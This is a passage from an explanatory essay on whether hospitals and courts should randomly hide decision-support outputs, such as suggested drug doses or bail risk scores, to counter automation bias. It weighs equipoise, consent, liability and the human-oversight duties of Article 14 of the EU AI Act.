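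Another defence of withholding is equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty among experts about which of two options is better. Doctors generally accept that a trial may then assign patients at random. When a hospital first installs software, it may not know whether doctors do better with it, so hiding half of the outputs could be as fair as any other trial. Once good evidence shows that the display helps, equipoise no longer justifies hiding the output for an individual order.

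Hiding a few outputs might make doctors better at handling the rest, so the policy's overall effect may remain uncertain. Defenders of withholding tend to compare policies, while objectors tend to compare the possible outcomes for one patient. If the policy raises overall accuracy and every eligible patient has the same chance of a hidden output, each has better prospects under it before the random draw. After the draw, the hospital knows which patient has lost out and could still help him by revealing the recommendation. The defence also fails if the policy only preserves skill for later patients, because today's patients would then be worse off without sharing in the benefit.

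Consent can answer part of the objection, but asking for it before every order could take longer than writing the order. A hospital could inform all patients of the policy and let them opt out. It would have to exclude patients who are unconscious or too ill to choose, and if many others opted out, the hidden orders would no longer represent its patients as a whole. Doctors also have a claim to be consulted, because the hospital is collecting data on their performance and they may find it hard to refuse their employer.

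Defendants are in a different position, since a risk score can count against them. Hiding it may spare one defendant cash bail and keep another in jail. The stronger objection in court is unequal treatment, because two people with the same record and the same judge could get different decisions because of a random draw. Judges already differ from one another, but the court would be adding this difference on purpose. It is also hard for a defendant waiting to hear whether he can go home to consent freely. The court can reduce the inequality by having the judge record a provisional decision, then look at the score before announcing the final one.

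Withholding advice only in low-risk cases answers much of the ethical objection. A hospital might hide suggested doses only for stable adults and have a pharmacist check each order before a nurse gives the drug. But doctors would then practise mainly on easy cases, although they need their skill most for difficult ones. They could practise the difficult ones using old cases or a simulator.

### Who is liable?

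In the project by Lawton and colleagues, clinicians and the actors playing their patients agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. The white paper calls such clinicians "liability sinks", by analogy with heat sinks. They absorb the blame for decisions that developers and managers made earlier and that clinicians could not control.

Random hiding adds another such decision. If a doctor chooses a wrong dose while the hospital's database contains the right one, she made the choice, but the hospital kept the information from her. The log would show exactly what the hospital hid and when. How a court would divide responsibility is uncertain and could change as decision support spreads. If most doctors come to consult such software, a lawyer could argue that treating a patient without it fell below accepted practice.

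Revealing the output later makes it harder to argue that the hospital withheld help, but it creates a record of every disagreement. A doctor who fears blame may then change a correct answer to match the software. A hospital that wants honest first answers should approve the policy in writing, accept responsibility for the effects of hiding the output, and not treat disagreement with the software as evidence of carelessness.

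### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, explicitly addresses over-reliance. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on a system's output), interpret the output correctly, and override it or decide not to use the system in a particular case.

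The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the duty on automation bias as a duty to enable awareness of it. That is a modest requirement, because instructions alone do not prevent automation bias, and a provider has little control over how many patients a doctor must see in an hour.

Article 14 neither requires nor forbids withholding. It lets a provider build oversight measures into the system or identify them for the organisation that uses it, and randomised display could take either form. The resulting data on how often doctors catch errors would be better evidence of effective oversight than their signatures.

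However, the article also requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A hospital that permanently hid doses that were mostly right would struggle to present this as oversight without evidence that patients benefited overall. The article also lets the doctor decide whether to use the system in a given case, and random hiding takes that choice away from her. A button that displays the recommendation would restore it.

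Leaving the final decision to a person does not exempt a system from these duties. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines.

The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets these dates:

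| Systems | Date from which Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems in use before these dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

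The rules for medical software may change again. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* explains that the simplest medical devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, are not high-risk. For other devices, the amending law lets the Commission limit duties that product law already covers equally well. A European Parliament committee wants to go further and remove overlapping requirements for AI medical devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants medical institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, but its position is not law.

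### When to withhold

| | Favours withholding | Rules it out, or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Software's error rate | About one in ten or higher | One in 100 or lower, unless the output appears after the expert's answer |
| Expert's unaided ability | Close to what the expert achieves with the software | The expert cannot do the task alone |
| Time | A few minutes to spare | An emergency |
| Consequences of a mistake | Small, or someone can correct it in time | Severe and irreversible |
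| What the expert sees when the output is missing | An empty box to fill in | A screen that looks like an all-clear |
| Other ways to practise | Few | Regular unaided work or good simulations |

The dosing software in the earlier examples is wrong on one order in 20, so its error rate falls between those of the two systems in the calculation. On the same illustrative figures, permanently hiding 10% of its recommendations would be worthwhile only if doctors' catch rate rose from 25% to 51%. If the software revealed each hidden recommendation after the doctor had entered her dose, a catch rate of 27% would be enough. The hospital should therefore reveal hidden recommendations once the dose is entered, always show them from the start for urgent and unstable patients, and test whether doctors catch more errors. If they don't, it could lower the probability of hiding a recommendation to the 1%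 or 2% needed for measurement and have doctors practise on old cases instead.
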